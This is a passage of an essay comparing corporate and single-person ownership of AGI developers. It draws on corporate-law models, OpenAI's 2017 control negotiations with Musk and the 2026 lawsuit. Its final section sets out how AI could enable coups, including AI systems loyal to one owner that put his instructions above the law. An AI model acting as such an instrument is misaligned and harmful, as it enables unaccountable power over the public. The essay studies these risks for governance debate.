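# Corporate or single-person ownership of a transformative technology: which leads to worse outcomes

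## What corporate and single-person ownership mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Private companies are doing most of the work towards it. When he wrote *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) knew of no leading project run by a national government or an international body. AGI would probably be a transformative technology, one that could change the whole economy and the balance of power, so it matters a lot who owns the company that builds it.

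Some people think a corporation would be the worse owner because the pursuit of profit overrides the scruples of the people inside it. Others fear a single person more because nobody can stop a sole owner who is wrong. Still others think the owner's identity makes little difference because competition, law and the technology itself push any owner towards much the same choices.

Part of the danger is technical, and any owner would face it. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an AI system more capable than people will pursue the goals its developers intend. Work on this problem is called alignment, and owners affect it indirectly when they decide how much time and money it gets and whether to release a system that still worries their engineers.

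### Control rights and cash-flow rights

Owning a firm involves two kinds of rights. Control rights are the power to decide what the firm does, including who runs it. Cash-flow rights are the claim to a share of its profits and of its sale value. The owner of a corner shop has both, but in a large company they often belong to different people. In the case of AGI, people argue mostly about control rights. OpenAI's founders fell out over control rights as early as 2017.

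Ownership of a corporation is more complicated than a shopkeeper's ownership of a shop. *Foundations of Corporate Law* (Armour, Hansmann and colleagues, 2017) lists five features that business corporations share across countries: legal personality, limited liability, transferable shares, management under a board, and ownership by investors. Almost all large firms in market economies have all five.

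Chief Justice John Marshall called the corporation "an artificial being, invisible, intangible" in the Dartmouth College case of 1819. Its legal personality means that the company itself owns the assets, signs the contracts and can be sued. A trained AI model therefore belongs to the company. Shareholders have rights against the company but don't own any part of the model.

Limited liability means that shareholders can lose no more than they paid for their shares. If an accident did more damage than the company could pay for, the victims would bear the rest. Transferable shares let investors leave without forcing the firm to close or repay them. Armour and colleagues attribute the anonymous stock market to this feature, along with the gradual shift of control away from investors. In most countries only corporations may raise equity on the public markets, which is one reason expensive projects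 are organized as corporations.

Shareholders elect a board of directors rather than run the company themselves. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. Directors must put the company's interests before their own (the duty of loyalty) and inform themselves before they decide (the duty of care). As Bostrom notes, American boards have considerable latitude in practice to weigh things other than immediate profit. They have more in a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance profit against a stated public purpose.

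According to Armour and colleagues, most of corporate law responds to three conflicts: between managers and shareholders, between controlling shareholders and other shareholders, and between shareholders and the people who have contracts with the firm, such as lenders and employees. None of these conflicts involves people who have no dealings with an AI company but might be hurt by its product. They rely mainly on other areas of law for protection.

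### How votes come apart from profits

A hypothetical firm has 100 shares, all with the same claim to profit. The founder holds 20 supervoting shares, which carry more votes than ordinary shares. Each of hers has ten votes, while each of the 80 shares held by outside investors has one. She is therefore entitled to 20% of the profits but has 71% of the votes (200 of 280).

Under ordinary voting rules, whoever holds a majority of the votes fills every seat on the board, so her 71% lets her choose all of the directors. The investors have four-fifths of the money at stake, but they cannot outvote her even when they all agree. They can sell their shares, or sue if she cheats them. She has final say over decisions that might reduce the firm's value, and she bears a fifth of any loss.

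A founder can keep control with much less than half the shares if hers carry extra votes. If she holds a fraction *s* of the shares, and each of hers carries *k* votes while everyone else's carry one, her fraction of the vote is *ks* / (*ks* + 1 − *s*). She has a majority when *s* exceeds 1/(*k* + 1), which is about 9% with ten votes a share. Bostrom sketches an AGI company with share classes of 1, 10 and 1,000 votes, though he offers the numbers only as an illustration and would ideally spread both votes and profits widely. With 1,000 votes a share, the threshold falls to about 0.1%.

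### Four types of owner

| Type | Who has the control rights | Who has the cash-flow rights |
|---|---|---|
| Sole owner | One person | The same person |
| Person-controlled corporation | One person, with most of the votes | Many shareholders, that person among them |
| Corporation under a small group or a trust | A few people acting together, or trustees | Many shareholders; trustees may have no claim at all |
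| Dispersed corporation | No shareholder alone; day to day, the board and managers | Many shareholders |

"Single-person ownership" covers both a sole owner and a corporation controlled by one person, because one person decides in both cases. Legal form does not determine the category, since a sole owner will usually hold the business through a company to limit liability and can replace its directors at will.

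SpaceX, a rocket company that also develops AI, is a person-controlled corporation. Elon Musk had roughly 85% of the votes in May 2026, the newspaper Mint reported shortly before SpaceX sold shares to the public. Walmart is closer to control by a small group, since the Walton family together controls nearly 45% of it, according to Nairametrics' *Top 10 richest people in the world as of December 2026* (2026). A trust can separate votes from profits completely, because trustees may choose directors to serve a stated purpose and earn nothing from the company's success. Some AI developers have arrangements like this.

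Means (1931), in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, studied the 200 largest American corporations and distinguished five kinds of control: through complete ownership, a majority of the stock, a legal device, a minority of the stock, or management. He saw that people could run large industrial firms with only "a modicum of ownership interest". Scholars now call a company with dispersed ownership a Berle–Means corporation, after the book Means published with the lawyer Adolf Berle in 1932. Cheffins, in *The Rise and Fall (?) of the Berle–Means Corporation*, asks why ownership and control separated in most big American companies. Cheffins and Bank describe the ownership of American public companies as far from uniform, though they keep the Berle–Means corporation as their point of reference.

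The line between dispersed and person-controlled corporations is less clear than it looks in the table, because one person can control a company with a minority of the votes. Someone with 30% will usually win when thousands of small shareholders hold the rest and few of them vote. That person can still be outvoted, but in most years the company will behave as though one person controlled it.

### Why a sole owner of frontier AI is unlikely

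Sole ownership is the simplest case to argue about but the least likely in practice, because frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) costs so much to build. Chang (2026) reports in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta expect to spend more than $720 billion on data centres and other capital goods in 2026, nearly three times as much as two years earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, includes SpaceX and gives a total of up to $828 billion. Amazon has budgeted $220 billion, while Google's parent Alphabet may spend $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta at most $145 billion and SpaceX at most $88 billion.

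The ten richest people in the world had a combined $2.8 trillion on 1 December 2026, according to Forbes figures reported by Nairametrics. One year of spending by those five companies equals about 30% of that. Only five people had a fortune larger than Amazon's budget for the year, according to the Bloomberg ranking for 12 November in IBTimes Australia's *10 Richest Men In The World* (2026): Musk, Jeff Bezos, Larry Page, Sergey Brin and Mark Zuckerberg.

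All five hold much of their wealth as shares in the same companies that are doing the spending, so that wealth is a poor source of money for sole ownership. A founder who sells shares to pay for data centres owns less of the company, and a very large sale would push down the price of his remaining shares. The valuations also fluctuate. Bloomberg's estimate of Musk's wealth fell from $977 billion earlier in the autumn to $813 billion on 25 November, according to IBTimes Australia, and was back up to $902 billion on 3 December, according to TASS's *Musk's wealth is $43 bln above combined fortune of world's next three* (2026).

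Musk is the one person who might be rich enough to be a sole owner. His fortune is about ten times what SpaceX plans to spend in 2026, but the company's costs are growing fast. Hargreaves Lansdown's broker note *SpaceX (Q3 Results)* (2026) estimates that one gigawatt of data-centre capacity costs around $30–50 billion, and SpaceX expects to add ten gigawatts in 2027. That would cost $300–500 billion, between a third and more than half of his fortune. The broker expects SpaceX to need more cash within six months. Instead of becoming its sole owner, Musk has listed SpaceX on the stock market, with a share structure that left him in control.

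The established companies are running short of cash too. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $556.9 billion on capital goods in the first nine months of 2026, more than the $542.9 billion their operations brought in, according to a Reuters analysis in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). This last happened in 2011.

These figures overstate what a single AGI project needs, since much of the capacity serves other customers and a developer can rent computing power rather than build it. Costs may also fall. A company that already had AGI might earn enough for its controller to buy out the other owners and become the sole owner. Hargreaves Lansdown says that, on an optimistic view, SpaceX could fund itself by 2028. But while AGI is being built, the developer will almost certainly need other people's money, so the relevant comparison is mostly between corporations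 with dispersed ownership and those controlled by one person.

### What "worse" can mean

Bostrom lists a dozen aims people have for AGI governance, from national security to scientific progress, and concedes that no structure can fully achieve them all. Three kinds of bad outcome matter most when comparing owners.

An owner may be worse because it makes catastrophe more likely, through either a failure of alignment or misuse. This difference could be enormously important without anybody being able to see it, because an owner who raised the chance of human extinction from 5% to 6% would usually look no different from one who had not. An owner may also be worse because it gains more unaccountable power, which nobody else can lawfully check or take away. Many people would object to that even if the owner used the power kindly. Finally, an owner may be worse because fewer people share in the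 income from the technology or get to use it.

Which form of ownership is worse depends on the kind of outcome being judged, because an owner can do well on one and badly on another. A sole owner who answers to nobody might shelve a dangerous system at a financial loss no ordinary board would accept. That would lower the chance of catastrophe but leave power concentrated in one person, who might then give away nearly all the profits. A corporation with dispersed shareholders might pay dividends to millions of pension savers and still release the same system too early.

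The three outcomes are not equally easy to repair. Governments can tax profits and distribute the money later, but extinction is permanent. Concentrated power may be closer to extinction than to unequal profits in this respect, because whoever has it can block the repair.

### Terms of a fair comparison

Comparisons of corporate and single-person ownership can easily confuse the effects of ownership with those of competition. A person-controlled firm racing four rivals will probably look more reckless than a corporation with dispersed ownership and no competitor, and the race may be the whole explanation. Bostrom proposes that companies open to investors from all over the world should develop AGI, and he treats whether there should be one such company or several as a separate choice. He calls government rules "the other half of the picture". He also points out that where several firms compete,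 one that declines to sell a harmful product may leave the sale to another, which would be true whoever held the shares.

A fair comparison therefore holds the technology, the number of rivals and the law fixed, and varies only who has the votes. This leaves out the effect that ownership itself can have on the number of rivals. Bostrom thinks foreign powers would have stronger reasons to start their own AGI projects if a privately held company led the field than if they could buy into the leader, though he expects the difference to be modest. Such arguments are legitimate, but whoever makes one should say that it is about how ownership affects the race, and not count the effects of the race as a fault of the owner.

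The people must also be comparable. Comparing a wise founder with a negligent board, or the reverse, shows very little. Shares can also be sold or inherited, so nobody can be sure today who will have the votes when AGI arrives. We can, however, compare the range of people who might plausibly hold those votes with the range of boards that might plausibly sit in their place. A defect that both forms of ownership share is not a reason to prefer either one. For example, people in poor countries would have very little say in a dispersed corporation, since few of them can afford shares. Bostrom grants this but asks "compared to what?", because they would plausibly have even less say in a company closed to outside investors.

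## The case that corporate ownership makes outcomes worse

OpenAI's founders thought they could develop AI more responsibly without investors expecting a return. In their founding statement (OpenAI, 2015), they called OpenAI a nonprofit research company, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and said it would build value for everyone rather than for shareholders. They wrote that nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive, but that when it did, it would be important to have a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for all ahead of its own interest. They also wanted people to share AI as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely", in the text that Conn (2015) reproduced the same day in *OpenAI Announced*, though the copy on OpenAI's website lacks the word "safely".

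Elon Musk, who originally co-chaired OpenAI with Sam Altman, has said he wanted it to be a counterweight to Google. In 2024 he sued OpenAI and Altman, by then its chief executive, alleging that they had betrayed the nonprofit's mission by working with Microsoft to make money from its technology. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, points out that Musk owned a rival AI company when he sued. That company, xAI, was a public benefit corporation for only about a year before it became an ordinary corporation, according to lecture slides by Gadinis (2026).

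Google is also an odd target for a complaint about corporations. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, cite it as a company whose founders kept voting control with a fairly small claim on the income. Musk's objections are therefore better evidence against profit-seeking than against ownership by many people. A stronger argument against corporate ownership starts from the fact that the person in charge is spending other people's money.

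### Who pays for caution

In *A Friedman doctrine*, the economist Milton Friedman (1970) described a corporate executive as an employee of the shareholders, who usually want as much money as possible within the law and ordinary ethical custom. An executive who cuts pollution further than the law requires, at a cost to profits, is spending the shareholders' money on a cause he chose. Friedman compared this to taxing people without having won an election. He saw no objection to a sole owner doing the same, because the owner "is spending his own money, not someone else's".

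Suppose the engineers at an AI company ask for six more months to test a system that worries them. A sole owner can agree and bear the cost. A hired chief executive has to persuade the shareholders that the delay will be profitable, or spend their money without asking. In practice, American boards have more latitude than this, but Friedman expected shareholders to fire an executive who used it. If the present shareholders didn't, others might take over once the share price had fallen and fire him then.

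Friedman was defending corporations. He thought companies should make money while governments decided how much to spend on things like pollution. His contrast counts against corporate ownership only if governments do that job badly or too late. Hart and Zingales add that his division of labour also requires shareholders to be able to use the profit to undo the damage themselves. Corporate charity poses no problem here, since shareholders can give money away just as well as companies can. But Walmart shareholders who worry about mass shootings can't easily use their dividends to reverse the effects of selling high-capacity magazines. AGI that escaped its developers' control would be a much worse case, because shareholders couldn't undo the damage with any amount of money.

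The argument for the proprietor also has a gap. Friedman excused him partly because a proprietor is far less likely than a large corporation to have monopoly power, so any costs he imposes on customers and employees will tend to be minor. The sole owner of AGI might have more market power than any corporation in history. Friedman's complaint about unelected people settling public questions would then apply to him as well. Sole ownership also allows him to spend his own money on caution but does not require him to.

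### Corporations as machines with one goal

In 2017, two science fiction writers made the more sweeping claim that corporations already resemble dangerous AIs. Musk had warned about a hypothetical AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the world in strawberry fields. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, Chiang (2017) responded that people had already built destructive machines without remorse or insight, and "we just call them corporations" (quoted in the blog post *Ted Chiang on the similarities between civilization-destroying AIs and Silicon Valley tech*). Charles Stross had a similar idea, which the blogger Boucher sums up as corporations being "slow-motion AIs".

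A corporation can keep pursuing profit even if everyone involved has misgivings, because it can replace the people who act on them. If a manager puts something else ahead of profit, the board can replace her with someone who won't. If an engineer refuses to work on a product, the company can hire another. A sole owner has nobody above him who can replace him, so he can change his mind or lose interest in money.

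Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) is a hostile reply to Chiang's essay, but it grants that the comparison is a good point. It also generalizes the point, arguing that evolution optimizes for reproductive fitness, capitalism for money and politics for electability, while human beings are "a weird edge case". Treating humans as an exception helps the case for a single owner. But if capitalism is doing the optimizing, a sole owner who competes for the same customers and engineers is part of it too.

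Chiang's comparison also doesn't explain why shareholders' scruples wouldn't restrain the firm. Shareholders are mostly ordinary people who don't want anyone to come to harm, and they elect the directors.

### Limited liability and the need for capital

Limited liability caps how much a firm's owners can lose when it causes harm. Suppose a company worth $100 million could earn another $20 million by releasing a product immediately, with a 1% chance of an accident that does $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, five times the profit, so the company should not release it. But the shareholders can lose only the company. They have a 99% chance of gaining $20 million and a 1% chance of losing $100 million, which leaves them $18.8 million better off on average. If the accident happens, the victims bear the other $9.9 billion.

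A sole owner usually has the same protection, which weakens this argument against corporations. Even an owner with unlimited liability could not pay for a catastrophe that cost more than his fortune. The remaining difference is that a sole owner with all his money in one firm would lose everything, whereas a pension fund would lose a small part of its portfolio. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that venture capitalists have a reason to encourage risky strategies, because they invest in many young companies hoping that one or two will do spectacularly well.

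The need to keep raising money probably matters more. OpenAI's backers pledged $1 billion in 2015, and its founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that over the next few years. They later decided they could not compete without much more capital, so they created for-profit subsidiaries and sold equity in them. Investors agreed to cap their profits at up to 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI advised them on its website to see the investment "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft invested $10 billion in early 2023. OpenAI then said that donations and capped profits could not cover the cost of developing AGI. According to Gadinis, its for-profit business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025 and still has a nonprofit parent.

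The nonprofit had no shareholders who could have voted to change its structure. The people running it changed the structure to get money they needed from profit-seeking investors. A sole owner could avoid this pressure only by paying for everything himself, which hardly anyone could do at current prices.

### Amoral drift

Hart and Zingales describe another way a firm can come to disregard moral concerns, even when most of its shareholders have them. In their model, a firm chooses between a clean action and a dirty one. The dirty action earns an extra profit *g* but does damage *d* to people outside the firm. Each shareholder gives that damage a weight λ (lambda) between 0, for someone who cares only about money, and 1, for someone who minds it as much as a loss of her own.

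A shareholder who owns a fraction α of the firm would gain α*g* from the dirty action. Hart and Zingales assume that she feels responsible for the same fraction of the damage, so she counts it as a loss of αλ*d*. The α cancels, and she votes for the clean action whenever λ is greater than *g*/*d*. They also assume that she votes as if she were pivotal, meaning that her vote decides the outcome, because her vote matters only in that case. When she is not pivotal, she doesn't feel responsible for the damage and ignores it.

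In their numerical example, the firm can make $100 cleanly, or $150 while causing $60 of pollution. Shareholders vote for the clean action if λ is above 5/6. Suppose they all do, so the firm's market value is $100. A bidder who cares only about money offers, say, $120 for the whole firm. He announces that once he has more than half the shares, he will force out everyone who refused, at a price that values the whole firm at $110.

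Each shareholder is better off selling, whatever the others do. If the bid succeeds, she gets the higher of the two prices. If it fails, she has sold at a premium and can buy her shares back for less. Her own sale will almost certainly not decide whether the bid succeeds, so her conscience has little effect on her choice. They all sell, and the bidder pollutes and makes $30. A board that expects this has a reason to choose the polluting action itself before anyone bids. Hart and Zingales call this process amoral drift.

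Takeovers shift firms only toward polluting more. A bidder who wanted to clean up a dirty firm would have to pay at least $150 for a firm that would be worth $100 once clean. Others who care about the pollution would rather someone else bore that loss. Hart and Zingales conclude that, without restrictions on takeovers, publicly traded companies will give much less weight to the harm they cause than privately held ones do.

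Hart and Zingales's result depends on what kind of conscience people have. A shareholder who followed Kant's rule, acting only as she could want everybody to act, would feel responsible for a harmful takeover even if her own sale of shares didn't affect whether it succeeded. If enough shareholders were like this, harmful takeovers would fail. But such people would also never shirk at work or overcharge for a used car, and Hart and Zingales point out that most of economics would have to change if everyone behaved that way.

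### Why a small shareholder may be more scrupulous than a sole owner

Because the size of a shareholder's stake, α, cancels out in the 2017 model, a sole owner and a tiny shareholder with the same conscience vote the same way. Broccardo, Hart and Zingales called the assumption behind this result ad hoc and dropped it in *Exit versus Voice* (2022). In their version, a shareholder gives weight to the whole effect of a decision on everyone else, including the other shareholders, however few shares she has.

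Dividing ownership among many shareholders can change whether a firm chooses a harmful option. Suppose the option would earn the firm 100 and cost outsiders 150, and everyone gives other people's gains and losses half the weight of their own. A sole owner compares his gain of 100 with half of 150, which is 75, and chooses harm. If a hundred people each own 1%, a shareholder who votes as if her vote will decide the outcome compares her gain of 1 with the effect on everyone else. The other shareholders would gain 99 and outsiders would lose 150, a net loss of 51, which she counts as 25.5. She votes against the harm, as do the other 99 shareholders, who face the same calculation.

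She has much less to gain than the sole owner, though she is no kinder. The table shows how much weight different owners would have to give other people before they voted against the same option. The owner with 20% of the shares could be the hypothetical founder whose supervoting shares gave her 71% of the votes.

| Share of the firm | Owner's own gain | Net effect on everyone else | Votes against harm if weight on others is above |
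|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | −150 | 0.67 |
| 20% | 20 | −70 | 0.29 |
| 1% | 1 | −51 | 0.02 |

Broccardo and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the chemical company DuPont. In 1984 the company chose to release the toxic chemical PFOA into the Ohio River, where it would do an estimated $350 million of damage, instead of burning it for $19 million. The Bronfman family then owned about 20% of DuPont, so burning the chemical would have cost them $3.8 million. They would have preferred to pollute if they weighted other people's losses at less than about 1% of their own. Burning it would have cost an investor with a diversified portfolio worth $500,000 about 19 cents. The calculation is hypothetical, and Broccardo and colleagues say they have no evidence that the family was involved in the decision.

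All this arithmetic treats an extra dollar as worth the same to everyone. A billionaire with more money than he can spend may care very little about the next billion, which would make him more cautious than the table suggests. But he may care a great deal about power or about being the first to build AGI, neither of which the table includes.

The small shareholders' votes don't protect anyone if control of the firm is for sale. Suppose a bidder offers them half of the extra profit, or 0.5 above the current price for each 1% holding, and threatens that anyone who refuses will be forced out at the current price. A shareholder with 1% gains 0.5 by selling. She would count the harm as a loss of about 25, but only if her sale decided the outcome, so she sells if she thinks the chance of that is below about 2% (0.5 divided by 25).

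The chance isn't always so low. If each of the other 99 shareholders was as likely to sell as not, it would be about 8%, and she would keep her shares. But once shareholders expect most of the others to sell, the chance falls almost to zero and they all sell. The bidder then goes ahead with a plan that every one of them would have voted against.

With these numbers, the corporation does no worse than the sole owner, who would choose the harmful option even without a bidder. It does worse only if people have stronger consciences. Suppose everyone gave others 80% of the weight they gave themselves. A sole owner would refuse the harmful option, because 100 is less than 120, and no bidder could afford to change his mind. A hundred shareholders with the same scruples would still sell if each thought he had less than about a 1% chance of deciding the outcome. So on this argument, corporate ownership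 is worse when control is for sale and the alternative is an unusually scrupulous sole owner. If the alternative is an ordinary person, a corporation whose shareholders get to vote may be the safer choice.

### Employees and suppliers at OpenAI

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* applies Hart and Zingales's idea to OpenAI and Anthropic, although neither company had scattered public shareholders for a bidder to buy out when the chapter appeared. Employees and suppliers take the bidder's place. The chapter calls them "superstakeholders" if the company cannot do without them and they hold a large claim on its future profits.

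The main evidence comes from November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman. The board had no shareholders to answer to and no duty to make a profit. But employees threatened to resign en masse, Microsoft assured all of them of jobs, and Altman was back within days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

Both the employees and Microsoft had a lot of money at stake. Employees had seldom had a chance to sell their equity, and after the firing outside investors began to pull out of a planned purchase. A sale eventually went through in February 2024, valuing OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and also supplied its computing power. Altman once told an interviewer that losing access to Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse OpenAI's work.

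The chapter presents its account of the employees' motives as speculation. They may have made the threat simply because they were loyal to Altman or thought the directors had handled the matter badly. Still, the episode shows that removing shareholders from the structure did not free the board from people with a financial interest in the outcome.

A sole owner would need engineers and computing power as much as a corporation would, but might pay for them differently. Startups pay in equity because they have little cash. Equity gives employees a huge gain if a risky strategy works, whereas people paid only a salary generally prefer a stable employer. If a sole owner could pay everyone in cash and match what his rivals' shares might be worth, his staff would have less reason to push for an early release.

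A company that has to pay staff in equity could make the number of shares depend on its safety record. But somebody would have to measure safety, and a researcher whose shares vest in three years has little to lose from a danger that appears in twenty. Another proposal is to raise cash by selling bonds that the company need not repay if it meets its social goals, but finding enough buyers would be difficult.

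### Companies that nobody can take over

If the sale of control causes amoral drift, founders could try to prevent the sale. This has already happened to some extent in the United States, where many companies can use a poison pill, which in effect forces a bidder to win a shareholder vote before taking over. Shareholders who dislike the bidder's plans can then vote against him. Hart and Zingales accept that amoral drift may be less serious than it used to be.

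Hart and Zingales think companies put profit ahead of other goals partly because directors and fund managers mistakenly believe they have a legal duty to maximize shareholder value. Martin Shkreli gave this excuse when his company, Turing, raised the price of the drug Daraprim fifty-fold. Hart and Zingales note that a company's only shareholder would be free to tell its directors to pursue something other than money, and they see no reason to treat many shareholders differently.

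A founder who wants stronger protection can keep supervoting shares, appoint like-minded directors who choose their own successors, or give a large block of shares to a foundation, as with the Danish brewer Carlsberg. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that such measures shift power from shareholders to the board or a controlling shareholder.

This can work because a founder with most of the votes knows that her decision settles the matter, so a bidder can't rely on her feeling that it makes no difference. With the earlier numbers, a founder who also has 20% of the profits would reject the harmful option if her weight on others was above 0.29. But if her weight is 0.2, the harm goes ahead even when all the other shareholders would have voted against it. This remedy for the corporation's defect is a form of single-person ownership, or of control by a small group, with whatever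 dangers those bring.

Investors may not indefinitely tolerate entrenching managers so that they can put a mission ahead of profit. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) object that OpenAI and Anthropic raise billions from people who want a profit and then let "self-appointed individuals" decide how much of it to give up for humanity's sake. They consider the conflict potentially unmanageable. Their objection resembles Friedman's complaint about executives who tax their shareholders. Entrenchment also makes it harder to remove incompetent managers, and Hart and Zingales think this drawback is often serious enough to make entrenchment unwise. Anthropic's version, a trust that may elect most of the board, has not yet been seriously tested.

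Shareholder votes on company policy would limit the drift without concentrating power. Broccardo and colleagues find that if most investors care even slightly about other people, such votes lead to the choice a benevolent planner would make. But fund managers now cast many of the votes. Households owned 80% of publicly traded American shares when Friedman wrote, and 27% by 2017. Only a fifth of environmental and social proposals won a majority in the first half of 2021, though that was up from 3% in 2016.

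The planner's result also assumes that everybody knows how much damage the harmful option would do. Walmart's shareholders have a fair idea of the harm high-capacity magazines can do. If an AI company asked its shareholders whether to release a new system, they would be weighing a fairly predictable profit against a catastrophe whose probability even the company's engineers might disagree about. The shareholders would also get most of their information about the risk from managers with a financial stake in the release.

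## The case that single-person ownership makes outcomes worse

In 2017 OpenAI's founders nearly agreed to terms that could have given one person control of AGI. They had concluded that the nonprofit needed billions of dollars for computing power, and that summer they and Elon Musk decided to set up a for-profit company. They then spent about six weeks negotiating who would control it.

OpenAI (2024) published emails and messages from these talks while Musk was suing it. OpenAI chose which ones to publish and added commentary, which is one party's account. The messages are better evidence because the people involved wrote them years before the lawsuit.

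### Musk's terms and his co-founders' answer

On 4 September Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, told co-founder Greg Brockman that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about having 50–60% of the equity. OpenAI says Musk also said he would need to be chief executive, and claimed on a call that he did not care about the equity personally but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. On 15 September his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation that was to become the new company.

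OpenAI says in its commentary that Musk demanded "absolute control". His own email to his fellow co-founder Ilya Sutskever was milder. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He would appoint four directors, while Sutskever, Brockman and Sam Altman would have three seats between them. As investors joined, the board would grow to 12 or perhaps 16 directors. With 16, Musk would have a quarter of the votes, which he called the least he was comfortable with. If all the other directors opposed him and his co-founders, he thought the four of them should probably lose.

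Based on shares alone, Musk's claim that his control would shrink was plausible. If he started with 55 of every 100 shares, he would lose his majority once the company issued ten more per 100 to other investors, since 55 is half of 110. A company that needed billions would probably have to issue many more shares than that.

But the board rules in the same email could have kept him in control. A new director would have needed the approval of all but one of the existing directors, so any two could block a candidate. If Musk and his co-founders had disagreed about whom to add, the board would have stayed at seven, with his four appointees in the majority. Musk described the plan as approximate and said he was very tired, so this may have been an oversight.

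Sutskever and Brockman's objection was about Musk himself. On 20 September 2017 they wrote to him that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them he didn't want to control the final AGI, but the negotiation had shown them how much control mattered to him. For example, he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. They expected him to keep his control as the company got closer to AGI, whatever his intentions at the time.

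They also reminded Musk of his own fear that Demis Hassabis, who ran Google's AI company DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". They argued that it made no sense to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to, when they could build one that ruled this out. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* has the same passages in its copy of their email from the court exhibits.

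Musk replied nine minutes later that discussions were over and that he would stop funding OpenAI until his co-founders firmly committed to staying. A few months later he proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla. They refused, and he left.

Sutskever and Brockman had a personal stake, since Musk's control would have come at the expense of theirs. They also admitted that the prospect of valuable equity had kept them from raising the problem sooner. They were suspicious of Altman too, and asked him in the same email why being chief executive mattered so much to him. They also worried about a plan to buy the chip company Cerebras through Tesla, because Tesla's duty to its shareholders might conflict with OpenAI's mission. Although they feared profit-seeking shareholders, they reopened the deal because they feared a single ruler.

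Musk's later actions give their prediction some support. At SpaceX, which has since absorbed his AI company xAI, he has kept control despite raising money from many investors. This is weak evidence about what he would have done at OpenAI, since he hadn't promised SpaceX's investors that his control would shrink.

### The trial in 2026

Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's shift to a for-profit structure reached court in Oakland in spring 2026. Altman, whom Musk was suing, testified that Musk had wanted a 90% stake and had talked about control passing to his children. The messages from September 2017 mention a stake of 50–60%.

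Musk told the court that "it's not OK to steal a charity", CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports. He also argued that he realized only in 2023 how far OpenAI had moved from its nonprofit roots, according to Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. His complaint is hard to reconcile with his own plans for a for-profit company. In a 2025 ruling, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had already noted evidence that he considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

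On 18 May a nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed the claims. Under the verdict form, jurors were to skip the merits if they found the claims late, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026). The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, and had no reason to decide whether Musk would have been a worse owner.

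Musk said he would appeal. Other claims in the case were still pending, so he first needed the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost, and he asked for one on 19 May. Mondaq reported some time after 10 August that she had not entered it and he had not filed a notice of appeal. On 26 November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still said only that he intended to appeal. The March 2027 trial it announces is in a separate antitrust case in Texas. An xAI appeal that has reached the Ninth Circuit concerns trade secrets, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

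### Why rulers need other people

Owning a company has never been enough to rule a country, so Sutskever and Brockman's fear of a dictatorship may sound exaggerated. Even dictators depend on soldiers, police officers and officials who could refuse to obey. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two ways this dependence restrains governments. If a government treats its security forces or their families too badly, they may stage a coup or fail to defend it against one. Members of these forces can also refuse particular orders, such as an order to shoot at a crowd.

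An owner who wanted to release a dangerous AI system, or use it against a government, would also need engineers to train it and other people to run it. Those employees could refuse, resign or tell a journalist.

Suppose an illegal plan needs the help of 100 employees, and each has a 5% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If the plan needs only five employees, that chance rises to 77%. Real employees influence one another, and an owner would choose the most loyal ones, so the 0.6% figure is probably too low. But the plan is still much more likely to stay secret when fewer people have to know about it.

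The owner needs fewer employees if AI can do their work. Similarly, automated surveillance and weapons would make a ruler less dependent on people who might disobey, and *Gradual Disempowerment* adds that AI could help a state predict protests and shut them down before they have any effect.

In 2017, Musk told his co-founders that this check, their ability to leave, was their greatest power. They answered that once it was really on track to AGI, the company would matter much more than any individual. They were probably right about the later stages, because a researcher's threat to resign is serious while the company needs her to finish the system but means little once the system can do her job.

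Employees don't always use their power to restrain the person in charge. At OpenAI in 2023, they used it to bring Altman back after the board fired him. Losing employees as a check therefore matters less than it would if they reliably took the cautious side. That check still matters against a crude seizure of power, which many people would refuse to join even if they liked their boss and owned shares in the company.

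### Three ways AI could help someone seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could let one person or a small group take over a country.

One danger is AI that is loyal to a single leader. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him, then order them to ignore a court ruling or an election result. The owner of an AI company doesn't command an army, but he could have the company's systems put his instructions above the law, and governments might come to depend on those systems.

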